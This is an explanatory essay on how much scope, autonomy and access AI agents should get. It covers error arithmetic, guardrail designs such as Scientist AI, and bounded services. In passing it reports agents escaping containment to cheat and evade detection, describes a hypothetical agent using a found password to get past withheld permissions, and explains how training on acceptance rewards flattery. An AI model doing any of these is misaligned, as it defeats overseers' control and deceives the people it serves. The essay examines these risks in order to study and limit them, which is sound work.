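# How broad a remit should autonomous AI agents have? Scope, competence and safety

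## Scope, generality, autonomy and competence

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, sending messages, moving money or operating machinery. A plain chatbot only produces text for a person to read. Most agents now in use combine a large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots, with ordinary software. The model plans a step, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, treat this loop as the defining feature of an agent. Chess engines and self-driving cars are also agents by that test. Agents built on language models differ in that a single one can process documents, answer customers and write software.

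An agent's abilities are uneven, or "jagged" as the field calls them. It is excellent in some domains, poor in others, and unreliable in different ways from a person. This makes it risky to connect an agent to everything an organisation runs, even though its versatility makes that tempting. People disagree a great deal about how much access an agent should have, partly because they confuse four properties: scope, generality, autonomy and competence.

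*Scope* is everything an agent is both allowed and able to affect: its tasks, its permissions and the systems it can reach. *Generality* is the range of kinds of task it can do. *Autonomy* is how far it acts without a person approving or checking its actions. *Competence* is how well it does a given kind of task, so a general agent has many competences, which may differ widely.

### How the properties come apart

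Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower works unattended but is not very competent or general. A future self-driving car that outdrove every human would be autonomous and highly competent, but it could only drive. Such a car could kill people, but it would pose very little risk of loss of control, where people can no longer effectively correct or stop an AI system.

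In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay proposing legal limits on the most powerful AI systems, Aguirre (2025) draws autonomy, generality and intelligence as three overlapping circles, with "intelligence" meaning competence at cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the region where all three overlap. Aguirre considers this region both the most useful and the most dangerous, and thinks only humans occupied it in 2025. Other definitions give the three properties different weight. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that tests AI models, includes OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and Google DeepMind's 2023 levels, which grade systems on competence and generality but not autonomy.

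Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions, each on a scale from 0 to 5. Their autonomy and generality mean roughly what the words mean here. Goal complexity is how far an agent can break a goal into subgoals and balance them against one another. Efficacy is the power to change things, which they work out from how much control the agent has over its surroundings and from what those surroundings are: a simulation, a setting in which the agent acts only through people, or the physical world. A slight influence on the physical world scores 3, the same as complete control of a simulation. They scored four systems:

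| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo has the same autonomy score as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it can only play Go. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general than the Waymo car but far less autonomous. The scores are the two authors' judgements about four systems, and both language models are now old, but four cases are enough to show that these properties need not rise together. The table has no column for competence, so AlphaGo's scores look low for a program that plays Go better than any human.

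### What an agent can do and what it may touch

Neither Aguirre's three circles nor Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions treat scope as a separate property. Aguirre includes it in generality, which he describes as "scope and task breadth". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy dimension comes closer, and they point out that the same underlying model can have very different profiles depending on the tools and environment people give it.

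Generality and scope should be kept apart. Generality comes largely from training, and the organisation that deploys a model can do little to change it. Somebody sets scope through passwords, network connections and rules. A very general model may have read access to one folder, while a crude script that does one thing may have administrator rights over a whole company's systems.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority for organisations that deploy agents, draws a similar line between an agent's "action-space" and its autonomy. Tools and permissions fix the action-space; instructions and the degree of human involvement fix the autonomy. Its illustration is a software engineering agent in four versions:

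- With a small action-space and little autonomy, the agent can list files but needs approval to read one.
- With the same small action-space and more autonomy, it searches and reads any file on its own initiative, but changes nothing and reaches no outside system.
- With a large action-space and little autonomy, it can browse the web and modify files, but a person approves each step or a fixed procedure dictates it.
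- With plenty of both, it browses, writes code, tests it and releases the result without asking.

The same model could be used in all four. A deployer can also greatly widen an agent's scope in one step by giving it control of a computer and browser instead of a few specific tools, which lets it do whatever a person could do at that computer.

A more competent model produces better answers, but competence does not give it the right to act on them. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) contrasts closed-world tasks, where the allowed moves and the test of success are fixed beforehand, with open-world work, where people have yet to settle what counts as evidence, which procedure applies and who may authorise the result. According to the paper, many failures of deployed systems involve a plausible answer that nobody had the authority to turn into an action.

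Aguirre observes that a chess program may make moves that nobody foresaw but will only play chess, whereas even the kinds of thing a general system will do are hard to predict. That unpredictability comes from generality and applies to what the system might attempt. What it can reach still depends on its scope, meaning the access it has, provided the access controls hold.

### From broad scope to near-total competence

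The worry about broad scope has a definite structure:

1. An agent with a broad scope will in time meet nearly every kind of situation within it, including the rare ones.
2. In some of those situations a mistake does severe harm that nobody can undo.
3. Nobody will catch those mistakes in time.
4. So the agent is safe only if it is competent almost everywhere in its scope.

*Near-total competence* will be the name for what the conclusion demands: doing acceptably in almost every situation the scope contains, including rare ones.

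The claim about exposure follows mostly from arithmetic. If a situation has an independent probability *p* of arising at each action, the chance of meeting it at least once in *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a million actions a day, the chance of meeting a one-in-a-million situation is 63% on the first day and 99.9% within a week. A single agent taking a few hundred actions a day could go years without meeting it, so the claim depends on the number of actions as well as the breadth of the remit.

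Whether an action can be reversed depends more on its consequences than on the action itself. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which it can reschedule, with one that emails people outside the organisation. Similarly, a database entry is equally easy to type whether or not it commits a company to a sale.

IMDA considers it impractical at scale for people to watch every agent workflow continuously for mistakes. Agents act faster than people can check, and constant requests for approval produce alert fatigue and automation bias, the habit of trusting whatever the machine proposes. Reid and colleagues cite a similar finding from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. People still have some opportunities, though, so this evidence does not support the word "nobody" in the argument.

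Could competence simply spread from familiar tasks to unfamiliar ones? The ability to complete tasks often does. The ability to complete them safely often does not, and Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, looked for the reason in a textbook control problem. A controller steers a system whose next state depends linearly on its present state, the controller's action and some noise. The task is a matrix *Q*, which sets how heavily each kind of deviation counts, and for every *Q* there is a best controller *K*(*Q*). One version of *K* gives the best result on average. The other gives the best result under the worst disturbances within a fixed limit, and stands in for safety. They then compared the Lipschitz constants of the two mappings, that is, the largest ratio of change in the controller to change in the task:

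Lip(*K*) = sup ‖*K*(*Q*₁) − *K*(*Q*₂)‖ / ‖*Q*₁ − *Q*₂‖

When the constant is small, similar tasks have similar solutions, so a learner that has seen some solutions can guess the rest. They proved that the constant is in many cases larger for the safe controllers, and that under certain technical conditions it can be larger by an arbitrarily large factor.

Their experiments support the same conclusion. They trained a simulated quadcopter to fly to a target, and a language model (LLaMA-3.2) to handle customer records, by imitating either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to copy on the training tasks, but the safe one was considerably harder to copy on new tasks. They measured how far the agents' behaviour was from the teacher's, not how often accidents happened, and the agents learned only by imitation, so broader or different training might still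 do better. Even so, an agent's success at unfamiliar work is poor evidence that it does that work safely.

An agent with near-total competence would be hard to recognise, even if one existed. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour in one situation does not guarantee similar behaviour in another, so predicting how an agent will behave across situations requires evidence from a very large variety of them. It also argues that nobody yet has enough of this evidence.

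The last step of the argument is the weakest. The premises require competence only where a mistake would be severe and permanent, which extends to almost the whole scope only if nobody can tell in advance where those places are. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that it is unrealistic to expect a general agent to have an accurate model of its world everywhere, and proposes certifying only the pieces that a particular goal requires. It notes that a single region where the model is inaccurate can invalidate a worst-case guarantee, even if the agent hardly ever passes through that region on the way to the goal. Certifying only the necessary pieces avoids this problem as long as the agent keeps to the certified paths, but this becomes harder to count on as its permissions widen.

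Supporters of four positions on how much to entrust to agents object to different parts of the argument. Those who would limit autonomy keep a person watching to catch mistakes. Those who would give each system a limited job do so that its mistakes can affect less. Advocates of containment accept general agents but limit the harm that failures can do. Those who would widen scope step by step try to establish competence gradually, extending an agent's permissions as its record improves.

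### The argument in numbers

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 0.8% of those actions are irreversible, and the agents get 0.1% of the irreversible ones wrong. All these figures are invented. They give 8,000 irreversible actions and eight irreversible mistakes a day, or nearly 3,000 a year, from agents that are right 99.9% of the time. In general:

irreversible mistakes per day = *N* × *r* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

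where *N* is the number of actions, *r* the irreversible share, *e* the error rate on that share, and *c* the fraction of those errors that someone catches beforehand, so far zero.

Dividing any one of *N*, *r* or *e* by ten reduces irreversible mistakes to 0.8 a day. Dividing *N* means giving up nine-tenths of the work. Cutting *r*, the irreversible share, to 0.08% requires backups, delayed payments and emails held as drafts. Improving competence alone is the most demanding option, because getting down to one irreversible mistake a year would require an error rate of one in 2.9 million irreversible actions, about 3,000 times lower than the starting figure.

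Catching 90% of the errors would also leave 0.8 a day. At two minutes a check, reviewing all million actions would take more than 4,000 people working eight-hour days, while reviewing only the 8,000 irreversible ones would take about 33. Each reviewer would check about 240 actions a day and encounter a mistake about once every four days. Attention slips in this sort of work.

The formula has no separate term for scope because scope affects all the other terms. Suppose the company connects its agents to a new payments system, and this adds 10% to the number of actions, doubles the irreversible share to 1.6% and, because the work is unfamiliar, doubles the error rate to 0.2%. The agents would then make 35 irreversible mistakes a day, more than four times as many as before.

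An average error rate can also hide the problem. If the agents' error rate rose to 1% on irreversible actions but stayed at 0.1% on everything else, their overall rate would rise only from 0.1% to 0.107%. Few dashboards would flag that, yet irreversible mistakes would increase from eight a day to eighty. But most irreversible mistakes are probably just embarrassing emails. If only one in a hundred did serious harm, the original eight a day would mean a serious one about every twelve days. This calculation also ignores that an early error in a long task can spoil later steps.

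Some organisations already do a rougher version of this calculation. Dayos, a business software company in Singapore whose experience IMDA reports, replaced its IT help-desk system with an agent. Beforehand, it scored every type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as those for password resets and access, now go through with no engineer involved, and a reviewer audits a sample afterwards. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not touch the last 10%, which includes security changes and releases of new software. This arrangement depends on sorting requests correctly. Dayos counts access requests as fully reversible, but while an administrator can withdraw access in seconds, that does not recover whatever someone copied while they had it.

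## The case for limiting autonomy

People who want to limit autonomy would extend something like Dayos's approval rule for repairs to general agents everywhere, so that an agent could propose a great deal but a person would keep the power to refuse. A veto is attractive because nobody has to know in advance where the agent is weak, and because it works whether the agent has made a mistake or is pursuing a goal that nobody gave it. Greater competence does not correct a wrong goal and probably makes it more dangerous. Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), points to recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified.

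### Five levels of control

The best-known statement of the position is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, by four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The paper ranks systems by how much of a program's behaviour the model decides. The last column of the table below gives an invented example, a program that handles customer complaints.

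| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide | Handling a complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Everything | Summarises the email for an employee |
| Router | Which fixed path to take | How each path works | Sends the email to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the tools do | Picks the refund tool and fills in the amount |
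| Multi-step agent | Which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop | Which tools exist | Looks up the order, pays the refund, writes to the customer |
| Fully autonomous agent | All of this, plus new code that it writes and runs | Nothing | Writes and runs a program that changes how the shop records refunds |

Mitchell and colleagues object only to the last level, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond preset constraints. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may create a security hole no developer foresaw or a process that bypasses a safeguard.

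"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" compares the benefits and risks of agents using claims from product pages, industry surveys, case studies, news articles and research. It draws fourteen values from these claims and assesses how each fares as autonomy rises. It concludes that risk grows for nine of them (accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness). It predicts both benefits and risks for the other five (assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability). An appendix instead places equity among the nine and humanlikeness among the five.

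Much of the growing risk comes from errors. Language models can produce plausible but false statements. When a simple processor does this, an employee can check the sentence. In a tool call, the same falsehood may lead the system to choose the wrong tool, and over many steps one error leads to the next until the original mistake is hard to find. Language models are also inconsistent, and each additional decision they make adds more variation. People may rely too much on an agent that seems human, and they are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right.

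Most of the remaining risk comes from what an agent can access. An agent that can buy things for someone could drain their bank account. One with access to both phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details. An agent that operates a computer through its screen can delete files or impersonate the owner without setting off any warning. Actions that are harmless individually may do damage in combination. An outsider who hijacks an agent can also use everything the agent has access to.

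The five values that bring both benefits and risks are less alarming. An agent that needs little guidance could help a blind person on a busy staircase, but it could also replace an employee. It saves time, but somebody may have to untangle a chain of its errors. A meeting assistant that shows how long each person has spoken might make a discussion fairer, though the model behind it has biases from its training data. Personalised answers are more relevant but can reinforce prejudices. Agents might help forecast wildfires, but the models they run on consume power and water.

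These arguments rest on careful judgement, with no measured accident rates to support them. Risk rises almost by definition as people cede control, because each extra action an agent can take unchecked is another that could go wrong. The arguments don't establish how much risk rises, and a fair comparison would also need the error rate of the people who would otherwise do the work. The paper finds no clear benefit in full autonomy, yet its appendix credits that level with the greatest possible automation and potential breakthroughs on environmental problems. Its authors more likely mean that those benefits are not worth the worst harms.

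Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. Human judgement would have been worth much less without those other systems to check against.

Mitchell and colleagues oppose full autonomy but favour "semi-autonomous" systems that leave people some control. They ask for reliable override systems, clear boundaries, and new methods for verifying that agents stay inside them, and they would accept even AGI on those terms. But their scale measures how much of the program the model controls, not whether anybody checks its actions. A multi-step agent with a payments tool can send money all day without approval and still count as semi-autonomous. All eight of the company's daily irreversible mistakes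 in the earlier calculation could happen at the fourth level. By contrast, an agent that writes code may be fairly safe if a programmer approves each command or it works in an isolated test environment. Banning the top level addresses agents that escape human limits, but preventing ordinary accidents also requires approval rules.

### A predictor with no goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a more radical proposal, which is to build very capable AI that is not an agent at all. They divide agency into three "pillars". Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are the actions open to a system, close to what scope means here. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, as when a chess program favours winning over losing. They argue that the dangers of losing control require all three,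 so removing any one would eliminate most of those dangers. Their "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals, and would only estimate probabilities and explain them.

They argue that current models can pick up goals by imitating people, who have goals, and through training that rewards the answers people like. Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, in 2025 to build the alternative. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also attributes flattery to this kind of training, since a model trained to please learns from the effects of its answers.

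The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that might explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = Σ P(*Y* | *X*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*)

*Y* is a possible answer, *X* is the question and *D* is the data, and the sum runs over theories *T*. A theory gets more weight, P(*T* | *D*), if it predicts the data well and less if it is long. Each extra bit in its description halves its prior probability, so a hidden agenda that added ten bits would divide that probability by 1,024. In practice there are far too many theories to sum over, so a neural network has to approximate the answer.

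With averaging, minority explanations still affect the prediction. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is dangerous, an ordinary network may settle confidently on the harmless theory. The Scientist AI, which averages over both, should report a substantial risk. Its training data would also distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them.

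### How the guardrail would decide

Such a system can serve as a guardrail, a check that an agent's proposed action must pass before the agent carries it out. Suppose an agent has to free up disk space and proposes deleting a folder that nobody has opened for two years. The company forbids agents to destroy records the company needs. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The guardrail generates plausible readings of the rule. "Needs" could mean records in daily use, or it could include records that the company must keep for tax purposes. Breaking either reading counts as harm.
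2. It considers what the folder might be. It gives a 90% probability to a leftover duplicate, whose deletion has a 0.1% chance of doing harm, and 10% to the only copy of old tax records, whose deletion has a 90% chance.
3. It averages: 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.09, a 9% chance of harm.
4. The company's limit is 1%, so the guardrail blocks the deletion. The agent can propose something safer, such as moving the folder to cheaper storage, or the guardrail can refer the case to a person.

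A system that considered only the likeliest explanation would have put the risk at 0.1% and let the deletion through.

LawZero's formal safety case refines the last step. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the risk of acting with the risk of abstaining, and block when

log-odds(harm if it acts) − log-odds(harm if it abstains) > α

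where the log-odds of a probability *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and α is a limit that people choose. If leaving the disk nearly full carries a 0.5% chance of harm, deletion raises the odds about twentyfold, a difference of 3.0. An α of 0.7 would permit roughly a doubling, so the guardrail still blocks. This version is better suited to emergencies, where a risky repair may be safer than no repair.

The guardrail blocked the deletion because it gave the tax-records theory a 10% chance. A guardrail with little knowledge of tax records might have given it 0.01% and allowed the deletion. So the need for near-total competence has partly shifted from the agent to the guardrail, which has to recognise danger throughout the agent's scope. Recognising danger is probably easier than doing all the agent's work, especially if the guardrail can detect when its estimates are unreliable, but it is still hard.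 The 2025 proposal requires a guardrail at least as capable as the agent it checks.

The 2026 proof is about something else: whether training might produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. It bounds the probability as follows:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. They expect *R* to be tiny because serious harm would require many false reassurances that fit together. They expect *C* to be small because training never rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers. They prove the inequality under stated conditions but have not measured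 *C* or *R*. The proof also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, attacks through malicious inputs, agents built on top of the predictor, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. The last exclusion would include mistakes by a guardrail trained on very few tax records.

### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has published much more theory than evidence. It has set out requirements for the step that would turn ordinary text into labelled claims, but has no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) mentions proposed experiments to test the assumptions, but reports no results. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components. The only experiment on LawZero's research page in late November tests whether existing language models can detect when researchers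 disturb their internal activity. They can, often with perfect accuracy, but this is little evidence of whether a guardrail would block the right actions.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a sympathetic article from November 2026, predicts that the first working products will arrive in 2027, starting with a guardrail for models such as Claude and Gemini. The Logic also describes the immediate goal as a tool that attaches to existing models. The 2025 plan was to adapt an existing language model for the first guardrail and train a true Scientist AI from scratch later. If the first product follows that plan, it will be built from a model that learned by imitating people, and the proof will not cover the product.

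### Failing the task instead of breaking the rules

Microsoft wants its models to limit their own actions, whereas a guardrail controls an agent from outside. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task they cannot complete within the rules, rather than look for a way around them.

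This is a sensible priority, because agents are usually strongly driven to finish their tasks. An agent moving a database might find that it lacks permission for the last step, and that a password in a nearby file would let it continue. Under the draft, it should stop and report that it could not finish, even though the owner might well have said yes. The owner loses some time, but the agent does not give itself access that someone withheld.

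The draft is weak because it relies on the model to follow it. Microsoft had not used it in training by September and plans a revised version to guide development from 2027, so nobody yet knows how well models will follow it under pressure. Even a model that follows the draft could make mistakes that break no rule. For example, an agent with full permission to delete old folders could destroy tax records without violating the draft.

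### When software carries out the advice

A predictor does more than advise once software acts on its answers automatically. For example, a user asks what an agent would do next to reach a goal, a script carries out the answer, and the result goes into the next question. Bengio and colleagues describe this process in the 2025 paper and warn that users could set it up by accident as well as on purpose. They also accept that answers can change the world without a script. An election forecast may sway voters, and if several different forecasts would each come true once published, choosing among them influences the outcome.

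Proponents reply that the predictor keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan forward unless somebody feeds its answers back in. They also say that users can guard against self-fulfilling forecasts by asking about a hypothetical world in which the predictor's answer has no effect, and that a second copy can judge whether releasing an answer would be dangerous. The 2026 paper adds that any agency the system needs should come from separate code that people can audit.

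Auditable code is a real improvement, since an inspector can read a goal in a script much more easily than one in a neural network. But a plan requested from the predictor may still involve gaining resources or avoiding interruption, because those steps help with almost any goal. Bengio and colleagues concede that such risks could return when users ask for plans. Nothing in the predictor prevents people from turning it into an agent, and competition gives companies a reason to do so. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for laws and treaties alongside technical measures. The objection refutes any claim that a non-agentic model is safe however people use it. It is weaker against the guardrail, which can only allow or block an action, because blocking usually leaves things as they were.

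### When a person has to approve everything

Human approval is also hard to carry out in practice. Checking every action would take thousands of people, all prone to the alert fatigue and automation bias that IMDA warns about. Staying alert becomes harder as the agent improves, and impatient users may then switch the approvals off.

None of these authors wants a person to approve every action, though. Mitchell and colleagues ask for overrides and boundaries, and Bengio and colleagues propose that the guardrail pass ambiguous or high-risk cases to people. Of the company's 8,000 irreversible actions a day, eight are mistakes. If a guardrail flagged 400 of those actions and caught 90% of the mistakes, two reviewers could handle the load. About one in 55 flagged actions would be a mistake, compared with one in a thousand of all the actions, so the reviewers should find it easier to stay attentive.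 Even if they caught every flagged mistake, an average of 0.8 mistakes a day would still get through without human review.

The 90% figure is invented, and no published test of the Scientist AI guardrail yet exists to replace it. Reviewers also need independent evidence, which the staff had in 1980. If the agent describes the folder as "old duplicates", a reviewer who reads only that description will probably approve the deletion. They would have to open the folder to find the tax records.

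## The case for systems that each do a limited job

A general agent clearing disk space may delete the only copy of some tax records, and a reviewer may approve the deletion without checking it carefully. A clean-up program that can open only temporary files can't delete the records. Its builders can list most of the situations it will meet, test it on them, and know roughly how much damage it could do. It still has to be competent, but only within a small scope. Companies also want large jobs done, so anyone who favours limited systems has to explain how such systems could do those jobs.

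### General ability without a general agent

The fullest explanation is Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a model that Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler treated general ability as a property of a large collection of services, whereas most earlier writing on superintelligence had imagined a single agent that outperforms people at everything. *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, defines a service as something that delivers a fixed result within fixed limits on resources and time. For example, a translation program translates a book in a few minutes and then stops. An agent told to make the book popular abroad has no natural stopping point, and more money and influence would nearly always help it.

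A service can do a limited job and still know a great deal. A translation system with expert knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology would translate better, but it would only turn one text into another. Drexler expects training to reinforce this focus, because a system that uses computing power for anything except translation scores worse for efficiency.

The collection becomes general because some of its services develop new ones. When somebody needs a job done that no existing service does, the development services interpret the request, suggest designs, and train and test a new system. Most learning happens at this stage and draws on experience from many deployed copies. The new system can stay fixed between upgrades, which makes it much easier to test. In *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, a summary of the 210-page report, Shah identifies this focus on how people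 develop AI as the report's core idea.

CAIS readily includes agents as one kind of product among many. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk that preceded the report of the same title, Drexler (2018) counted self-driving cars as both agents and services because they plan and act but pursue a bounded goal.

### How services would design a bridge

Drexler's main worked example is engineering design. Suppose a town council wants a footbridge. The bridge is invented, but the stages follow Drexler's:

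1. A conversational service discusses the bridge with the council and turns its wishes, sketches and examples into an informal description.
2. Another service turns the description into specifications, such as the span, the load and the budget, and asks the council about anything ambiguous.
3. Design services generate candidate bridges, simulate them and score them. The scoring includes requirements that nobody thought to mention, such as not blocking the riverside path.
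4. A library stores good designs for later jobs.
5. Further services look for faults in the best candidates. The council then sees three options, perhaps the cheapest, the longest-lasting and the one that spares the most trees, and picks one.
6. Builders put up the bridge, and its performance helps developers improve the design services.

None of these services has the goal of getting a bridge built. Winning over councillors would not help the simulator do its job, and it has no access to the council's bank account. The council decides what the bridge is for and which trade-off to accept.

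Drexler thinks people would keep strategic decisions for themselves. Competition pushes people to hand over control when seconds count, as in missile defence or high-speed trading, but strategy unfolds more slowly. A system that can make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options, so leaders gain little by giving up the choice. Even a leader in a hurry can pick an option on instinct, or approve a plan beforehand that allows for fast responses.

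An adviser can still steer the person who chooses. If developers train it on how things turn out, its expected score is

P(client accepts the advice) × value of the result if the client accepts

Suppose an adviser is scored on a bridge's value multiplied by its chance of acceptance. A bridge worth 10 points has a 50% chance when described honestly, so it scores 5. A bridge worth 7 points has a 90% chance with a flattering description and scores 6.3, so training would favour the worse bridge. Drexler would score advice only on the bridge's value, which removes the reward for persuasion. He concedes that competition may still favour services that tell customers what they like to hear.

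Drexler applies the same approach to curing cancer, a standard example of a goal too broad to entrust to one agent because the agent might steal resources or kidnap test subjects to achieve it. Under CAIS, separate services would model cells, run experiments, analyse data and compare research proposals. People would oversee spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment, as laws and institutional rules usually already require.

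Splitting a job also creates handovers, and something can go wrong at each one. If a job passes through ten services that are each right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, about 90% of jobs come out right. Checks that catch nine-tenths of the mistakes at each handover would raise this to 99%. Such checks require a clear definition of a correct intermediate result, which is easier to write for a bridge than for a negotiation with a supplier.

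### Strong tools without AGI

CAIS is partly a forecast and partly advice, whereas Aguirre wants laws. He would allow AI systems to be highly autonomous, highly general or highly intelligent. With more care, he would also allow them to combine two of these properties, but he would prevent them from combining all three until people can make that safe. He favours tools such as narrow systems with superhuman skill, general systems that only answer questions, and general assistants of modest ability.

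Aguirre's proposal starts with computing power. Governments would cap the total computation behind a model at 10²⁷ operations and its running speed at 10²⁰ operations a second. The first cap is higher than the total anyone had used for a model by March 2025. Developers would have to report their figures once they reached a hundredth of those levels. Only a handful of companies make the necessary chips, so he thinks governments could enforce the caps.

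Aguirre's proposal also relies heavily on liability. Anyone who created or operated a system high in all three properties would be strictly liable, meaning responsible for the harm it did even if they had been careful. Companies could return to ordinary fault-based liability by showing that their system was small, weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Judges could halt dangerous training, and a licensing regime would eventually require developers of the most capable systems to give numerical safety guarantees before building them. Each guarantee would consist of a probability and a reason to believe it.

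Many useful tools would fit easily under the caps. AlphaFold, for example, needed about a hundred-thousandth of the computation of GPT-4. But computation is a rough measure of danger, and a fixed cap would soon allow more capable models as algorithms improved. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a 10²⁷-operation model with about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, far below the cap. He accepts that governments might have to lower the cap.

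The three properties are also hard to separate. Aguirre admits that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general model may be easy to make autonomous. A customer could therefore turn a passive model sold under the lighter rules into an agent, just as users could with the Scientist AI. Not every narrow system is safe, either. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it only answered questions.

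Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, wants similar systems but proposes no ban. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he calls for AI with superhuman ability in particular domains and real restrictions on its autonomy. His main example is MAI-DxO, a medical system that he reports reached 85% on difficult diagnostic cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors reached at most about 20% and ordered more expensive tests. The result is impressive, but solving published cases is only part of a doctor's work. The comparison with doctors also doesn't show whether MAI-DxO beats a general model, which a buyer choosing between products would want to know.

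Suleyman's plan is less narrow than the medical example suggests. He also wants to give everyone a personal companion that helps them learn, act and get through daily life, which is a very general job. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the effort as part of an attempt to catch up in the race to AGI. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* that Microsoft was prepared to give up some capability in exchange for human control. Suleyman acknowledges that less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely, and he thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate to solve this problem.

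### Would general agents win anyway?

The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by Gwern, argues that competition will defeat any attempt to confine AI to giving advice, partly because human involvement limits speed. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the time a process takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose an AI drafts a purchase order in one minute and a person checks it in two. Even an infinitely fast AI would make the process only 1.5 times as fast, so the better the AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person.

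People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", human players worked with programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later they mainly picked among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern's less familiar claim is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn more efficiently. For instance, a medical trial that can stop once the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a trial with a fixed size needs. Gwern also gives a short proof that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions.

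The proof assumes that the agent has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help, and it concerns the best possible agent. A real agent with an unnecessary power to act has an extra way to fail. The economic argument is harder to dismiss. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the 2025 AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates it for language models, arguing that laboratories are making their systems more agentic because users want that and it makes business sense.

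All this counts against AI without autonomy, but an AI can be autonomous within a limited job. A trading program can act a thousand times a second and still only trade, and Drexler expects competition to favour that sort of automation. Many of the choices that improve learning also happen inside the computation. For example, an image recogniser can decide which part of a photograph to examine closely without being able to send an email.

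The two sides disagree mainly about broad jobs. A single agent avoids handovers, and can use what it learned from a customer's complaint when it reorders stock. After the 2018 talk, someone asked Drexler whether a system with general learning and universal competence would be more competitive. He replied that agents are great, and that the question is what kind of agent and for what scope. He also doubted that it made sense to train one system on everything, and asked what single reward would cover organic chemistry, ancient Greek and tennis-playing robots.

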